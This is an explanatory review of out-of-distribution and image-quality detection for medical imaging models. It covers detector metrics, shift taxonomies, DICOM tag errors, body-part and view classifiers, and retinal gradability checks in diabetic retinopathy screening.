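# Detecting out-of-distribution and ungradable inputs to medical imaging models

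## What makes an image unfit for a model

Medical imaging models are computer programs, nearly all of them now neural networks, that take a scan, film or photograph and return a finding, such as whether pneumonia is present, a grade of diabetic eye disease, or the outline of a liver. Developers build a model from a collection of past images and usually measure its accuracy on images held back from the same collection. In a hospital, the model also receives other kinds of images. Someone sends a knee film to the chest model, a patient moves during a retinal photograph, a new scanner goes into service, or a patient has a disease missing from the training data. The model still returns a finding in the same format as for any other image.

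A distribution is the range of images that a source produces, together with how often it produces each kind. Images of the kind a model was trained on are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch images that differ in kind from the training data, in appearance, content or both. Image quality assessment tries to catch images of the right kind that are too poor to read. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sets out a principle that both serve, that a diagnostic system should give no diagnosis on cases beyond its validated expertise. A learned model's validated expertise covers only the kinds of images on which someone has measured its performance.

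### Why a model returns an answer for any image

To train a classifier, developers gather images with known labels, say "normal", "pneumonia" and "effusion" (fluid around the lungs). The network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers at an inner layer, its features, amount to a compact description of the image, and the last layer turns them into one raw score per label, a logit. With $K$ labels and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, a final step called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

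$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

During training, the software compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the correct label would get more probability next time. After enough adjustments, the network does well on images like those in the collection, but this procedure does not address any other kind of image.

The softmax divides each label's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all three labels. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 whatever the logits are, which leaves nothing for "none of these". With only two labels, one of them always gets at least 50%. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Logits of 12, 10 and 9 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and so do logits of 2, 0 and −1. If a chest film produced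 the first set and a knee film the second, their probabilities would be identical. The knee film's low logits, the one hint that it matched none of the labels very well, would be lost.

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. The top probability does tend to be lower on out-of-distribution images than on correctly classified ones, so it has some use for comparing images, but a value of 91% should not be read as a 91% chance that the model is right.

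An obvious fix is to add an "other" label and train the model on out-of-distribution images too. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argue in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that the supply of such images is potentially infinite, so this approach takes a lot of computation and becomes intractable. Some methods still train on a sample of them, in the hope that the model will also recognize kinds it hasn't seen.

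Many medical models instead end with a separate yes/no output for each disease, because a chest film can show several diseases at once. These outputs don't have to add up to a fixed total, but the model still has to give an answer for every image. If a knee film produces a low value on every output, the result is "no disease found", the same as for a healthy chest.

### From a score to a decision

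Since the model itself has no way to decline, developers add a check. A detector computes a detector score $s(x)$ for an image $x$, a number that says how unfamiliar the image seems. It might be the distance between the image's features and those of the training images, or simply the top probability with its sign reversed. A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a decision. In the notation of Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the field:

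$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \quad \text{(treat as OOD)} \\ 0 & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \quad \text{(accept)} \end{cases}$$

A gate is a check that runs before the model and accepts or rejects each image. Abstention means withholding the model's answer, usually so that a human reads the image instead. Some detectors can't be gates because they need the model's own features or output, so they run alongside it. *AT-CXR* (2025), a triage system for chest X-rays, combines both arrangements. For each film, it uses numerical measurements of the image to compute a distance from a reference set. It also computes a classifier's confidence in the target label, and passes both numbers to a routing step.

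Developers usually set the threshold $\tau$ so that the check accepts 95% of a held-out set of in-distribution images. This means that one good image in twenty goes to a human unnecessarily.

Researchers mostly report two measures of a detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random unfit image as more unfamiliar than a random fit one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of out-of-distribution images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

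If a detector gives twenty fit images scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five unfit images scores of 4.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30, there are 100 possible pairs of one fit and one unfit image. The unfit images score higher than 4, 18, 19, 20 and 20 of the fit images, respectively. The detector therefore ranks 81 of the 100 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Accepting 95% of the fit images means accepting nineteen of the twenty, so any image that scores above 19 is rejected. The unfit images with scores of 4.5 and 18.5 are still accepted, and because they are two of the five unfit images, the FPR@95 is 40%.

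Hendrycks and Gimpel call an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 "good", though they describe this rule of thumb as debatable. A detector with such a score can still accept two in five unfit images. In a test by Liang and colleagues on small everyday photographs, a simple detector had an AUROC of 0.953 but accepted 34.7% of the out-of-distribution images. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, while a clinic uses only one. It also doesn't account for how rare unfit images are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false.

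The meaning of "false positive" also varies between papers, because they differ on which class counts as positive. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positive, so their false positives are OOD images that the detector accepted, as in the example. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that raise a false alarm when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the OOD ones. With the scores above, catching at least 95% of the five unfit images means catching all five. The threshold then has to drop below 4.5, and the gate rejects sixteen of the twenty fit images, for an FPR95 of 80%. The same detector and scores therefore give 40% under the first convention and 80% under the second, although the two metrics have nearly the same name.

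AUROC stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped and the scores are negated. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, if $S$ is the score of an image from one class and $E$ that of an image from the other, then $P(S > E) = P(-E > -S)$. FPR@95 does depend on which class the 95% refers to. It is safest to check this for each figure, because a paper's choice of positive class doesn't always settle it. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, calls OOD images positive but measures FPR@95 at the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data pass.

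### Kinds of unfit image

Some images are unrelated to the model's task, such as a wrist film sent to a chest model, a brain scan sent to a retinal model, or a photograph of a document. Others show the right part of the body but were acquired or prepared incorrectly. For example, the patient may have stood sideways for a model built for frontal views, or an export program may have inverted the grey levels or saved the image in the wrong file format.

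An ungradable image is of the right kind and appears to be correctly prepared, but its quality is too poor for the question being asked. The same image can be ungradable for one question and adequate for another. A slightly blurred retinal photograph, for example, may hide the tiny vessel bulges of early diabetic disease but still show a large haemorrhage. An ungradable image is not necessarily unfamiliar to the model. If the training collection contained plenty of blurred retinal photographs, another one is in-distribution, and a detector of unfamiliar images would probably not flag it even though the detail is missing.

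Finally, a technically perfect image can show something absent from the training data, most importantly a disease for which the model has no label. For models with separate outputs for several diseases, Hong and colleagues distinguish "simple OOD", where an image shows only unknown conditions, from "hybrid OOD", where it shows a known and an unknown condition together. Hybrid OOD is harder to detect because part of the image looks like the training data. For example, a model could correctly report an effusion but miss an unlisted disease beside it.

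### Three classifications

Researchers classify unfit images in several ways, and the same term can mean different things in different papers. Three schemes cover most cases.

Cao and colleagues sort unfit images by what went wrong between patient and model, and define three use cases for a detector. The first is to reject inputs *unrelated* to the evaluation, such as an MRI scan or a wrist film given to a model for chest X-rays. The second is to reject inputs that are *incorrectly prepared*, which include those with blur, poor contrast, the wrong view, the wrong file format or processing, or a changed acquisition protocol. The third is to reject inputs *unseen* because of a selection bias in the training data, such as an image of a disease missing from that data. In their chest X-ray experiment, the model had to recognise ten of the fourteen findings in a large public collection of frontal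 films. Everyday photographs, written symbols and skeletal X-rays represented unrelated inputs. Side views, films with the beam passing from front to back, and children's films represented incorrect preparation. Frontal films with the four remaining findings (enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung) represented unseen disease.

This scheme has no separate category for ungradable images. It puts poor-quality retinal photographs in the incorrectly prepared group, along with images taken under a changed protocol, which may still be legible.

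Gutbrod and colleagues sort images by how far they depart from the training data, starting from three levels used in OpenOOD, a benchmark built on everyday photographs. Covariate-shifted images look different but keep the same labels. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data in content or style, which makes them hard to separate from it. Far-OOD images typically differ in both content and style. In their benchmark for microscope slides of tumours, images that differ mainly in the scanner are covariate-shifted. Images of other cancer types, some from dogs, are near-OOD. Images of cervical and breast cell samples with different stains, from separate medical applications, are far-OOD.

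Gutbrod and colleagues depart from OpenOOD on two points. One version of OpenOOD groups covariate-shifted images with in-distribution ones, on the view that a good model should handle both. Gutbrod and colleagues instead test whether a detector can tell them apart, because medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, and a model that handles every scanner may be unattainable. They also count an image as near-OOD, even though its label is still valid, if its context differs so much that one can reasonably expect unreliable classification.

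That second change addresses an objection by Hong and colleagues, who sort inputs by *what* has changed. In the general framework they criticise, covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, the distribution of images, while semantic shift introduces a new class and so also changes $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels. For a classifier of dogs and cats trained on colour photographs, a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift and a photograph of a frog is a semantic one. Hong and colleagues consider a chest X-ray model that has a label for lung opacity, and two images from patients with that condition, a poor-contrast X-ray and a slice from a CT scan. Both count as covariate shift because the label applies to each, but the model may still read the X-ray correctly, while its output on the CT slice is meaningless.

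One scheme groups seven factors that can change into three types of shift. *Contextual shift* is a change of modality (the imaging technique, such as X-ray, CT or MRI) or of body area. *Semantic shift* is a new class of target, such as a new disease. *Covariate shift* covers the other four factors, which are imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and processing, and cohort (the group of patients). Images with a contextual shift should be rejected outright. Images with a semantic shift are worth keeping, because a physician can label them for a later version of the model. Training data should already include variation in the covariates, so an image flagged for a covariate shift points to a gap that more data could fill.

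### Cases that divide the schemes

The schemes classify the knee film the same way and mostly do so for the unseen disease, but they differ on the cases in between. An asterisk below marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions or its closest example, rather than stated in the scheme itself.

| Image and model | Cao and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
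| T2-weighted brain MRI, model for T1-weighted MRI | incorrectly prepared* | covariate-shifted | covariate* or contextual* |
| CT of the same patient, same model | unrelated* | near-OOD | contextual* |
| Child's chest film, model for adults | incorrectly prepared | covariate-shifted* or near-OOD* | covariate |
| Film with a pacemaker, model for films without implants | unseen* | near-OOD* | covariate |

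T1- and T2-weighted scans come from the same MRI machine but use different signal timing. Fluid looks dark on T1 and bright on T2. Gutbrod and colleagues' brain model uses T1-weighted scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The same two labels apply to T2-weighted scans, so they class those scans as covariate-shifted. The labels also apply to CT scans of the same people, but they make an exception and class these as near-OOD because features drawn from CT may not match those from MRI. CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly and calcium deposits more clearly, and both are relevant to the classification.

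It is not obvious that the T2 scan should be exempt from the same treatment. A network trained only on images with dark fluid may also have trouble when the fluid is bright. The exception depends on how one expects the model to behave, and careful people may disagree about that. The scheme of Hong and colleagues is also ambiguous here, because the decision to reject the scan depends on how narrowly "modality" is defined. They name MRI as a single modality, which would make T2 a change of protocol and thus a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues describe the step from T1 to T2 as a change *of* modality, which would make it a contextual shift and call for outright rejection.

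Cao and colleagues group the child's film with incorrectly prepared inputs, although nobody prepared it incorrectly. If the model was trained only on adults, the film meets their definition of the unseen group, which is based on selection bias, because whoever assembled the data selected adults. Hong and colleagues classify the film under cohort, which seems the better fit and suggests adding children's films to the training set as a remedy. Until someone does, a clinic still needs the gate to keep such films from the model.

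Pacemakers are the hardest of the four to classify. It is unclear whether a pacemaker counts as new content or a change in appearance, because it adds an object to the image but leaves every disease label as valid as before. Hong and colleagues again choose cohort, because the training data lacked patients with implants. Gutbrod and colleagues summarise Cao and colleagues' unseen group as covering unseen conditions or artefacts, which would include a pacemaker, and equate that group with near-OOD.

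### Unfit for which task?

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) labelled by hand half of the frontal films in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, according to whether they showed a pacemaker, some other support device or no device. They trained models to recognise pleural effusion using only the device-free films and treated the pacemaker films as OOD. In a parallel test, they trained on men's films and treated women's films as OOD.

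Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training set and task. A woman's chest film can be OOD for a model whose training set excluded women, though it would be ordinary for a model trained on both sexes. A film showing a pacemaker can also be OOD for some models, but CheXpert has a label for support devices, and a model trained to predict that label should not reject films because they contain one.

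Whether an image is unfit for a model can depend on the model's task. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to name the instrument in smoke-free frames from gallbladder operations, then tested detectors on frames containing smoke from sealing tissue with heat. At medium levels, the smoke was often in parts of the frame that contained no instrument, and they suggest that the network's features barely reflected it. They argue that the same smoke would probably have mattered more if the task had been to name the organ, because it could hide the organ itself. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about segmentation, the task of outlining a structure pixel by pixel. A model that outlines COVID-19 lesions in the lung may be given scans with a new class of target, such as the lesions of a fungal pneumonia, but in their view this cannot happen to a model that outlines the liver, since the organ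 is the same class of thing in every patient.

If fitness depends on the model and its task, one could drop the classifications and define fitness by the model's results. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) does this. It argues that abnormal data have no strict definition, and that researchers therefore set up artificial tests without measurable clinical impact. It instead weights each image by how much the downstream model's performance drops on it, so it needs no sharp line between in-distribution and OOD images.

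*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) classifies images as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each segmentation model. It compares the model's outline with a reference outline using the Dice score, which measures their overlap from 0 to 100%. An image is in-distribution if the model scores at least 95% on it and OOD otherwise, so the same scan can be OOD for one model and in-distribution for its replacement. The authors consider 80% acceptable for clinical use but prefer 95% because outlines that score this high are unlikely to need editing. When a model had fewer than two images above 95%, they lowered the threshold to 80%.

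The results-based definition reflects what a clinic cares about. Applying it requires a reference outline for every image, which is available in a study but not when the model is in use. The definition also counts a scan as "out-of-distribution" whenever the model fails on it, whether the scan is unfamiliar or familiar but difficult. It therefore equates unfamiliar images with wrong answers, although the two do not always coincide.

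## Checking body part, modality and view

The simplest gate checks whether an image has the body part, modality and view that the model is designed for. It doesn't need the model's features or a reference outline, and for most scans the information it uses should already be in the file.

### Reading the header

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). As *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* explains, each file holds both the pixels and the metadata so that the two can't be separated by mistake. The metadata is in a header, a list of fields called tags, such as "Modality", "Body Part Examined" and "Series Description". A routing program can apply rules to these tags. For a chest model, it might forward a file if the modality is X-ray, the body part is chest and the view is frontal, and hold everything else.

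Wrong tags are common, partly because scanners fill in many of them from preset protocols. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a header with "MRI Brain" in one field and "MRI Abdomen" in another, which can happen when a busy technologist has no time to change every default. Staff also sometimes pick a preset meant for another body part because of a patient's anatomy, according to *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* notes that software that removes patients' identities from files can also delete useful tags. If tags decide which images a model receives, a chest model will be given a knee film tagged as a chest and will miss a good chest film whose tag is blank.

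Measured error rates for body-part labels vary widely. In *Deep Learning Body Region Classification of MRI and CT examinations* (Raffy, Pambrun and colleagues, 2021), the "Body Part Examined" field was accurate for only 22.3% of CT studies and 58.3% of MRI studies in the test data. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists reviewed the body-part labels of ordinary X-rays and corrected 3.9% of them at one hospital and 12.8% at another.

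Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions of an error. Raffy and colleagues divided the body into 17 regions for CT and 18 for MRI, and they complain that some institutions write "knee" where others write "lower extremity". Mitsuyama and colleagues started from six broad groups, in which both names would fall under "extremities". A lookup table can correct inconsistent names but not a knee film labelled as a chest.

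The recorded view is no more reliable. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that the "Series Description" tag named a view for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest films. Relying on the tag would have mislabelled a side view as frontal in 2.9% of the films where it named a view.

For MRI, the program also needs the sequence type, such as T1 or T2. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* reports that nearly half the sequences from two research programmes lacked the "Sequence Name" tag. It also cites an earlier study that found false headers in over 15% of images. *Deep Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Learning Cluster-Oriented Representations of Medical Images* gives an error rate of 15.5% from a small study, which may be the same one, so the two figures may not be independent.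 Missing tags are less of a problem if the program can work out the sequence from other tags.

Even a correct tag may be too coarse. An abdominal CT usually includes the bottom of the lungs, and a whole-body CT includes everything, so one body-part tag cannot identify which slices a liver model should process.

### Checking the pixels

The next step is to check the tags against the image. Raffy and colleagues trained a model to identify the body region in a single cross-sectional slice, then smoothed the labels along each series to remove isolated errors, such as one "knee" label in the middle of a chest scan. They used scans from one American healthcare network for training and scans from another for testing. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained one classifier to sort X-rays by body part and another to identify the view and rotation of chest X-rays. The table compares the classifiers with the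 tags.

| Images | Tag correct | Pixel classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| CT, 17 regions (Raffy and colleagues) | 22.3% of studies | 92.5% of slices |
| MRI, 18 regions (Raffy and colleagues) | 58.3% of studies | 92.3% of slices |
| X-rays, body part, second hospital (Mitsuyama and colleagues) | 87.2% | 98.5% |
| Chest X-rays, view, first hospital (Mitsuyama and colleagues) | 96.7% | 98.5% |

The CT and MRI rows compare studies with slices, so only the X-ray rows are roughly comparable. Raffy and colleagues also excluded planning scans, reconstructions in other planes, processed images and files with very few pixels. Hospital archives contain many of these, and a gate would have to handle them.

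Mitsuyama and colleagues built web tools that compare each film's label with the classifier's prediction and flag disagreements for a person to check. At their second hospital, 12.8% of labels and 1.5% of predictions were wrong. If these errors were independent, such a tool would flag about 14% of films, and about 90% of the flagged films would have a wrong label. The label and prediction would both be wrong on about 0.2% of films, and the tool would miss these only when both gave the same wrong answer. The errors are probably not fully independent, because a chest film that includes much of the abdomen is ambiguous to both people and networks.

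For CT, a model can estimate position along the body instead of choosing from a list of regions. Schuhegger (2021), in *Body Part Regression for CT Images*, trained a network to give each slice a score that changes steadily from one end of the body to the other. Training penalises the network for putting slices in the wrong order, which requires no manual labels because the order is already known. A table then converts ranges of scores into body regions. A program can also use the scores to crop a whole-body scan to the part that a given model can read. If the scores don't change along the scan as they should, the method returns "NONE" instead of a body part, which can expose a corrupted or wrongly assembled file.

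Both groups' body-part classifiers always output one of their own labels, so they would label a photograph of a document as a body part. The diagnostic models they would protect have the same limitation.

### A chest classifier that can reject knees

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, addressed this by training a chest classifier to account for other kinds of images. They trained CheXnet, a widely used network, on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest films. It had a separate output for each of 14 findings, and they added a fifteenth for "no finding". They then tested it on three sets of non-chest X-rays: IRMA, a varied collection from which they had removed the chest films; MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays; and children's hand films from a bone-age dataset.

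Without a detector, the classifier accepted every foreign image and reported lung disease on all of them. Wollek and colleagues give this an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.5, which any system that accepts everything would get, even if its network's outputs contained useful information. When they used the largest raw output as a detector score, the average AUC rose to 0.726.

Their own method, in-distribution voting, changes both the training and the decision. During training, the network also sees foreign images, for which the correct answer is zero on all fifteen outputs. A healthy chest film should instead get a high value for "no finding", so the outputs for a knee and a healthy chest no longer look alike. Each output $c$ then has its own threshold $t_c$, and the system accepts an image $x$ if

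$$p_c(x) > t_c \quad \text{for at least one } c$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the value of that output. A single vote is enough to accept an image, and rejection has to be unanimous. If every threshold were 0.2, a healthy film with 0.9 for "no finding" would pass, while a knee with no output above 0.05 would not. The check adds no computation when the model is in use.

Wollek and colleagues compared voting with several other detectors, including one that used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The table shows AUCs. Each version of voting used 3,088 foreign training images.

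| Detector | Foreign images in training | IRMA | MURA | Bone age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | IRMA and photographs | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Voting | IRMA only | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Mahalanobis distance | none | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Voting | everyday photographs only | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Largest raw output | none | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |

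The 0.999 depends on having the right foreign images. The network had trained on other films from IRMA, a collection varied enough that it could also recognise hands and arms as foreign. When Wollek and colleagues trained only on the full set of children's hands, the AUC was 1.00 on other hands but 0.71 on IRMA. That network had apparently learned to reject hands rather than anything that isn't a chest. The photographs-only result is probably a better guide to performance on unanticipated inputs, and there the Mahalanobis distance did better without using any foreign images.

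Increasing the number of photographs to 217,818 raised the AUC on foreign X-rays to between 0.97 and 1.00 but lowered the average AUC for the chest findings from 0.830 to 0.802. With only 3,088 foreign images, the chest results hardly changed.

All the acceptable films in the test came from one collection and all the foreign films from others, so a network could have separated them partly by traces of how each collection was processed. Wollek and colleagues could have checked this with the chest films they removed from IRMA. If voting had rejected those too, it would have been responding to the collection as well as the body part.

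### A pipeline for chest films

A film of the correct body part can still have the wrong view, reversed greys or writing across it. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a four-stage pipeline that corrects some of these faults and marks other films for review. They developed and tested it on one film from each of 21,862 patients, drawn from 39 centres in seven countries. It is mainly meant for cleaning up image collections before training a model, and it took about 17 seconds per film even with 100 processors and a graphics card.

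AutoQC starts with brightness. It applies each file's look-up table, which converts stored values into display greys, and this made films from different manufacturers more alike. It also corrects films with inverted greys. It then finds writing and markers on the film and paints over them with plausible background. This removed all annotations from 88.5% of films and some from 2.3%, and failed completely on 0.4%. The remaining films had none to remove. In 0.47% of films, the software mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for an annotation and painted inside the lungs, so a diagnostic model used in a clinic would analyse lung tissue that AutoQC had made up.

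AutoQC cropped borders from 57.2% of films, and Selby and colleagues found no case where it cropped too much. It also checks each film's aspect ratio, for which the best limits in the development data were 0.85 and 1.48. According to *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*, a trade-press summary, the pipeline detects side views and misoriented films with high sensitivity and specificity and also flags pacemakers, but the summary gives no figures.

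The quality score was the weakest check. It caught only 34.0% of poor films, although it passed 96.7% of good ones. Most of the misses had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one of the test collections. When films with those two faults were excluded, the score caught all the remaining poor films, which had faults such as blur and low contrast. A hospital whose films have scratches can expect a detection rate closer to 34.0%.

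Text on the films can also affect the gate itself. Selby and colleagues trained networks to identify the frontal projection, meaning whether the beam passed from back to front or front to back. A network trained on unaltered films was significantly less accurate when they removed the text, so it had partly relied on the label. Networks trained on films without text did well whether or not the test films had text.

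### Does the gate need a neural network?

Developers who know which kinds of foreign image to expect may not need a complex model to detect them. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, compared two ways of distinguishing colour photographs of the retina (fundus photographs) from other images. The dataset had 61,143 images, and the foreign ones included chest X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs and other kinds of retinal image. One method computed 39 hand-designed measurements, such as brightness, colour and roundness, and passed them to a set of 100 decision trees. The other was a small neural network.

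Both the trees and the network had an AUROC of 1.000 at every resolution. At the lowest resolution, the trees were right on 99.9% of the external test images and took 31 milliseconds per image, against 99.7% and 183 milliseconds for the network on the same processor. Loading the network accounts for 173 of those 183 milliseconds, but a clinic's server would keep the model in memory. Without loading, the network takes 10 milliseconds and the trees 16. The trees have a clearer advantage in transparency, since their decisions rest mostly on whether the image is round, has dark corners and has a smooth texture.

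The accuracy figures can mislead because only 597 of the 15,234 external images were fundus photographs, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored 96.1%. The trees scored 98.5% at half resolution, which is about 230 errors. If all of those were fundus photographs, the gate would have rejected more than a third of the fundus photographs in the set. The AUROC of 1.000 means the ranking was almost perfect, so the errors must have come mainly from the fixed threshold of 0.5, which didn't suit the new data. Most of the other images were ultra-wide-field photographs of the retina, which count as non-fundus in this study, and the rest were skin photographs and endoscopy frames. Both methods had been trained on all three kinds.

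### Where the easy success ends

Quarter turns are easy to detect. Mitsuyama and colleagues report more than 99.9% accuracy in telling upright chest films from upside-down and sideways ones, although the discussion section of their paper gives 99.3%. They did not test films tilted by fifteen degrees in the same way.

Cropped films are harder to judge. The body-part classifier has a class for chest films that cut off part of a lung, and its accuracy for that class was 99.8% at the second hospital. Only 655 of the 91,490 films there belonged to the class, so a classifier that never assigned the label would have scored 99.3%. The 0.2% error rate amounts to about 180 films, which could include more than a quarter of the incomplete chests. Cropping could also cause errors at the retinal gate, because a fundus photograph trimmed to a square inside the circle has no round outline or dark corners.

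Some mistakes affect the patients who most need a reading. Mitsuyama and colleagues found that their view classifier sometimes mistook a back-to-front (PA) film of a patient with a large heart for a front-to-back (AP) one, because the heart looks bigger in AP films. It also mistook some frontal films of patients with severely curved spines for side views, and a gate that accepts only frontal films would reject them. Similarly, Raffy and colleagues list implants and fractures among the reasons limbs are difficult to classify in CT and MRI.

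Neither group tested its classifiers properly on children. Mitsuyama and colleagues excluded patients under 18 wherever ages were available, and Raffy and colleagues had too few children to include in the final analysis. Even a body-part classifier that correctly recognises a child's chest will pass it to a model trained only on adults, so the patient's date of birth in the header is a more direct check.

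## Images too poor to grade

An image can show the right part of the body in the right view and still be ungradable, meaning too poor for the task at hand. Much of the evidence on gradability comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina. Patients can have quite advanced disease without symptoms, so screening programmes photograph the retina and refer anyone with more than mild disease to an eye specialist. Some programmes now use software to grade the photographs.

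### Poor images and unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar images can miss a blurred photograph if the training data contained many like it. It could also give a high score to a sharp photograph from a new camera if the training data lacked that camera's colours, even though an ophthalmologist could easily grade the photograph. The operator should retake the blurred photograph. Retaking the sharp one on the same camera would not help, and someone has to test whether the model works with that camera.

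One small public dataset, DRIMDB, labels poor-quality images separately from outliers. According to *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), an expert labelled the dataset's 216 images as good (125), poor (69) or outlier (22). A classifier trained only on the good and poor photographs might call a knee film "poor" because it shows no retinal vessels, but nothing in the classifier's training ensures this.

Whether a photograph is gradable also depends on whether it shows disease. One clear haemorrhage in a half-dark photograph is enough to refer the patient, but ruling out disease requires a clear view of the whole area. A quality gate that runs before the disease model can't account for this, because it rejects the photograph before the model has processed it.

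### What graders require

The usual training set for retinal quality checks is EyeQ, which *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (2019) introduced. Two experts graded 28,792 photographs from an existing screening collection, looking for blur, uneven illumination, low contrast and artifacts. They also checked whether two landmarks were visible, the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* (2023) summarises the three grades as follows:

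| Grade | Criteria | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | no quality faults, all structures clearly visible | 16,818 |
| Usable | all structures present, faults affect at most 20% of the retina shown | 6,434 |
| Reject | disc or macula missing, or faults affect more than 20% | 5,540 |

By these criteria, 19% of the photographs were ungradable. The 20% limit is a compromise, because a small haemorrhage could easily lie in a blurred patch covering 15% of the photograph.

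A hospital project, *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also required 80% of the image to be gradable, but tied its criteria more closely to the disease by requiring that the reader be able to locate small haemorrhages, especially around the macula. The team labelled more than 17,000 of the hospital's own photographs as gradable or not and trained a classifier on them. To test the classifier on EyeQ, they had to merge "good" and "usable" into one class.

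An operator can't tell from a single label what to fix. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* therefore adds heat maps that mark the areas that most influence the classifier's output. Other systems use a separate detector for each fault.

### How far graders agree

A quality classifier learns the strictness of the people who labelled its training data, and strictness varies a lot between graders. In *Accuracy and reliability of retinal photo grading for diabetic retinopathy*, four graders assessed the same 244 photographs. Individually, they judged 8%, 15%, 18% and 25% of them ungradable.

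*The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, a study in Kenya, followed up 105 photographs that one grader had called ungradable. A second grader considered 46 of them gradable and reported retinopathy in 11 of those. Either the first grader would have discarded useful evidence, or the second reported disease that the photographs didn't show.

Software can be at least as reliable as human graders at judging whether an image is gradable. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of 29,943 images from Thailand's national programme, adjudicators reviewed a sample of images on which Google's algorithm and the regional graders disagreed about gradability. For retinopathy, they agreed with the algorithm 70.9% of the time and with the regional grader 29.0% of the time. For swelling of the macula, another complication of diabetes,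 they agreed with each about equally often.

Researchers counting ungradable images also have to decide how to treat disagreements. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* classes an image as ungradable whenever its two quality controllers disagree. This gives a higher ungradable rate than either controller would alone, unless one of them rejected every image the other did.

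### Retake, dilate or refer

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system that could give a result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. They followed this procedure:

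1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the fovea, the middle of the macula.
2. Within seconds, a quality algorithm checks the area of retina shown, the focus, the colour balance and the exposure. If the photographs are inadequate, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.
3. The operator retakes inadequate photographs, with up to three attempts in total.
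4. If these fail, the patient gets eye drops that dilate (widen) the pupil and let in more light. The operator waits until both pupils are at least 5 mm wide or 30 minutes have passed, then makes up to three more attempts.
5. If all six attempts fail, the system returns "insufficient quality" instead of a finding.

Based on the published percentages, about 38% of the 852 participants with a completed reference grade had inadequate photographs at the first attempt, and about 27% still did after two more attempts. Dilating the pupils with drops reduced this to 3.9%, or 33 people, and accounted for most of the improvement.

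Dilation takes time, so it is useful to predict which patients will need it. *Risk factors for nondiagnostic imaging in a real world deployment* (2024) analyzed an American health system's records from before it began dilating pupils automatically after a failed attempt. The study identified factors associated with failure so that staff could give drops to the patients likely to need them before taking any photographs.

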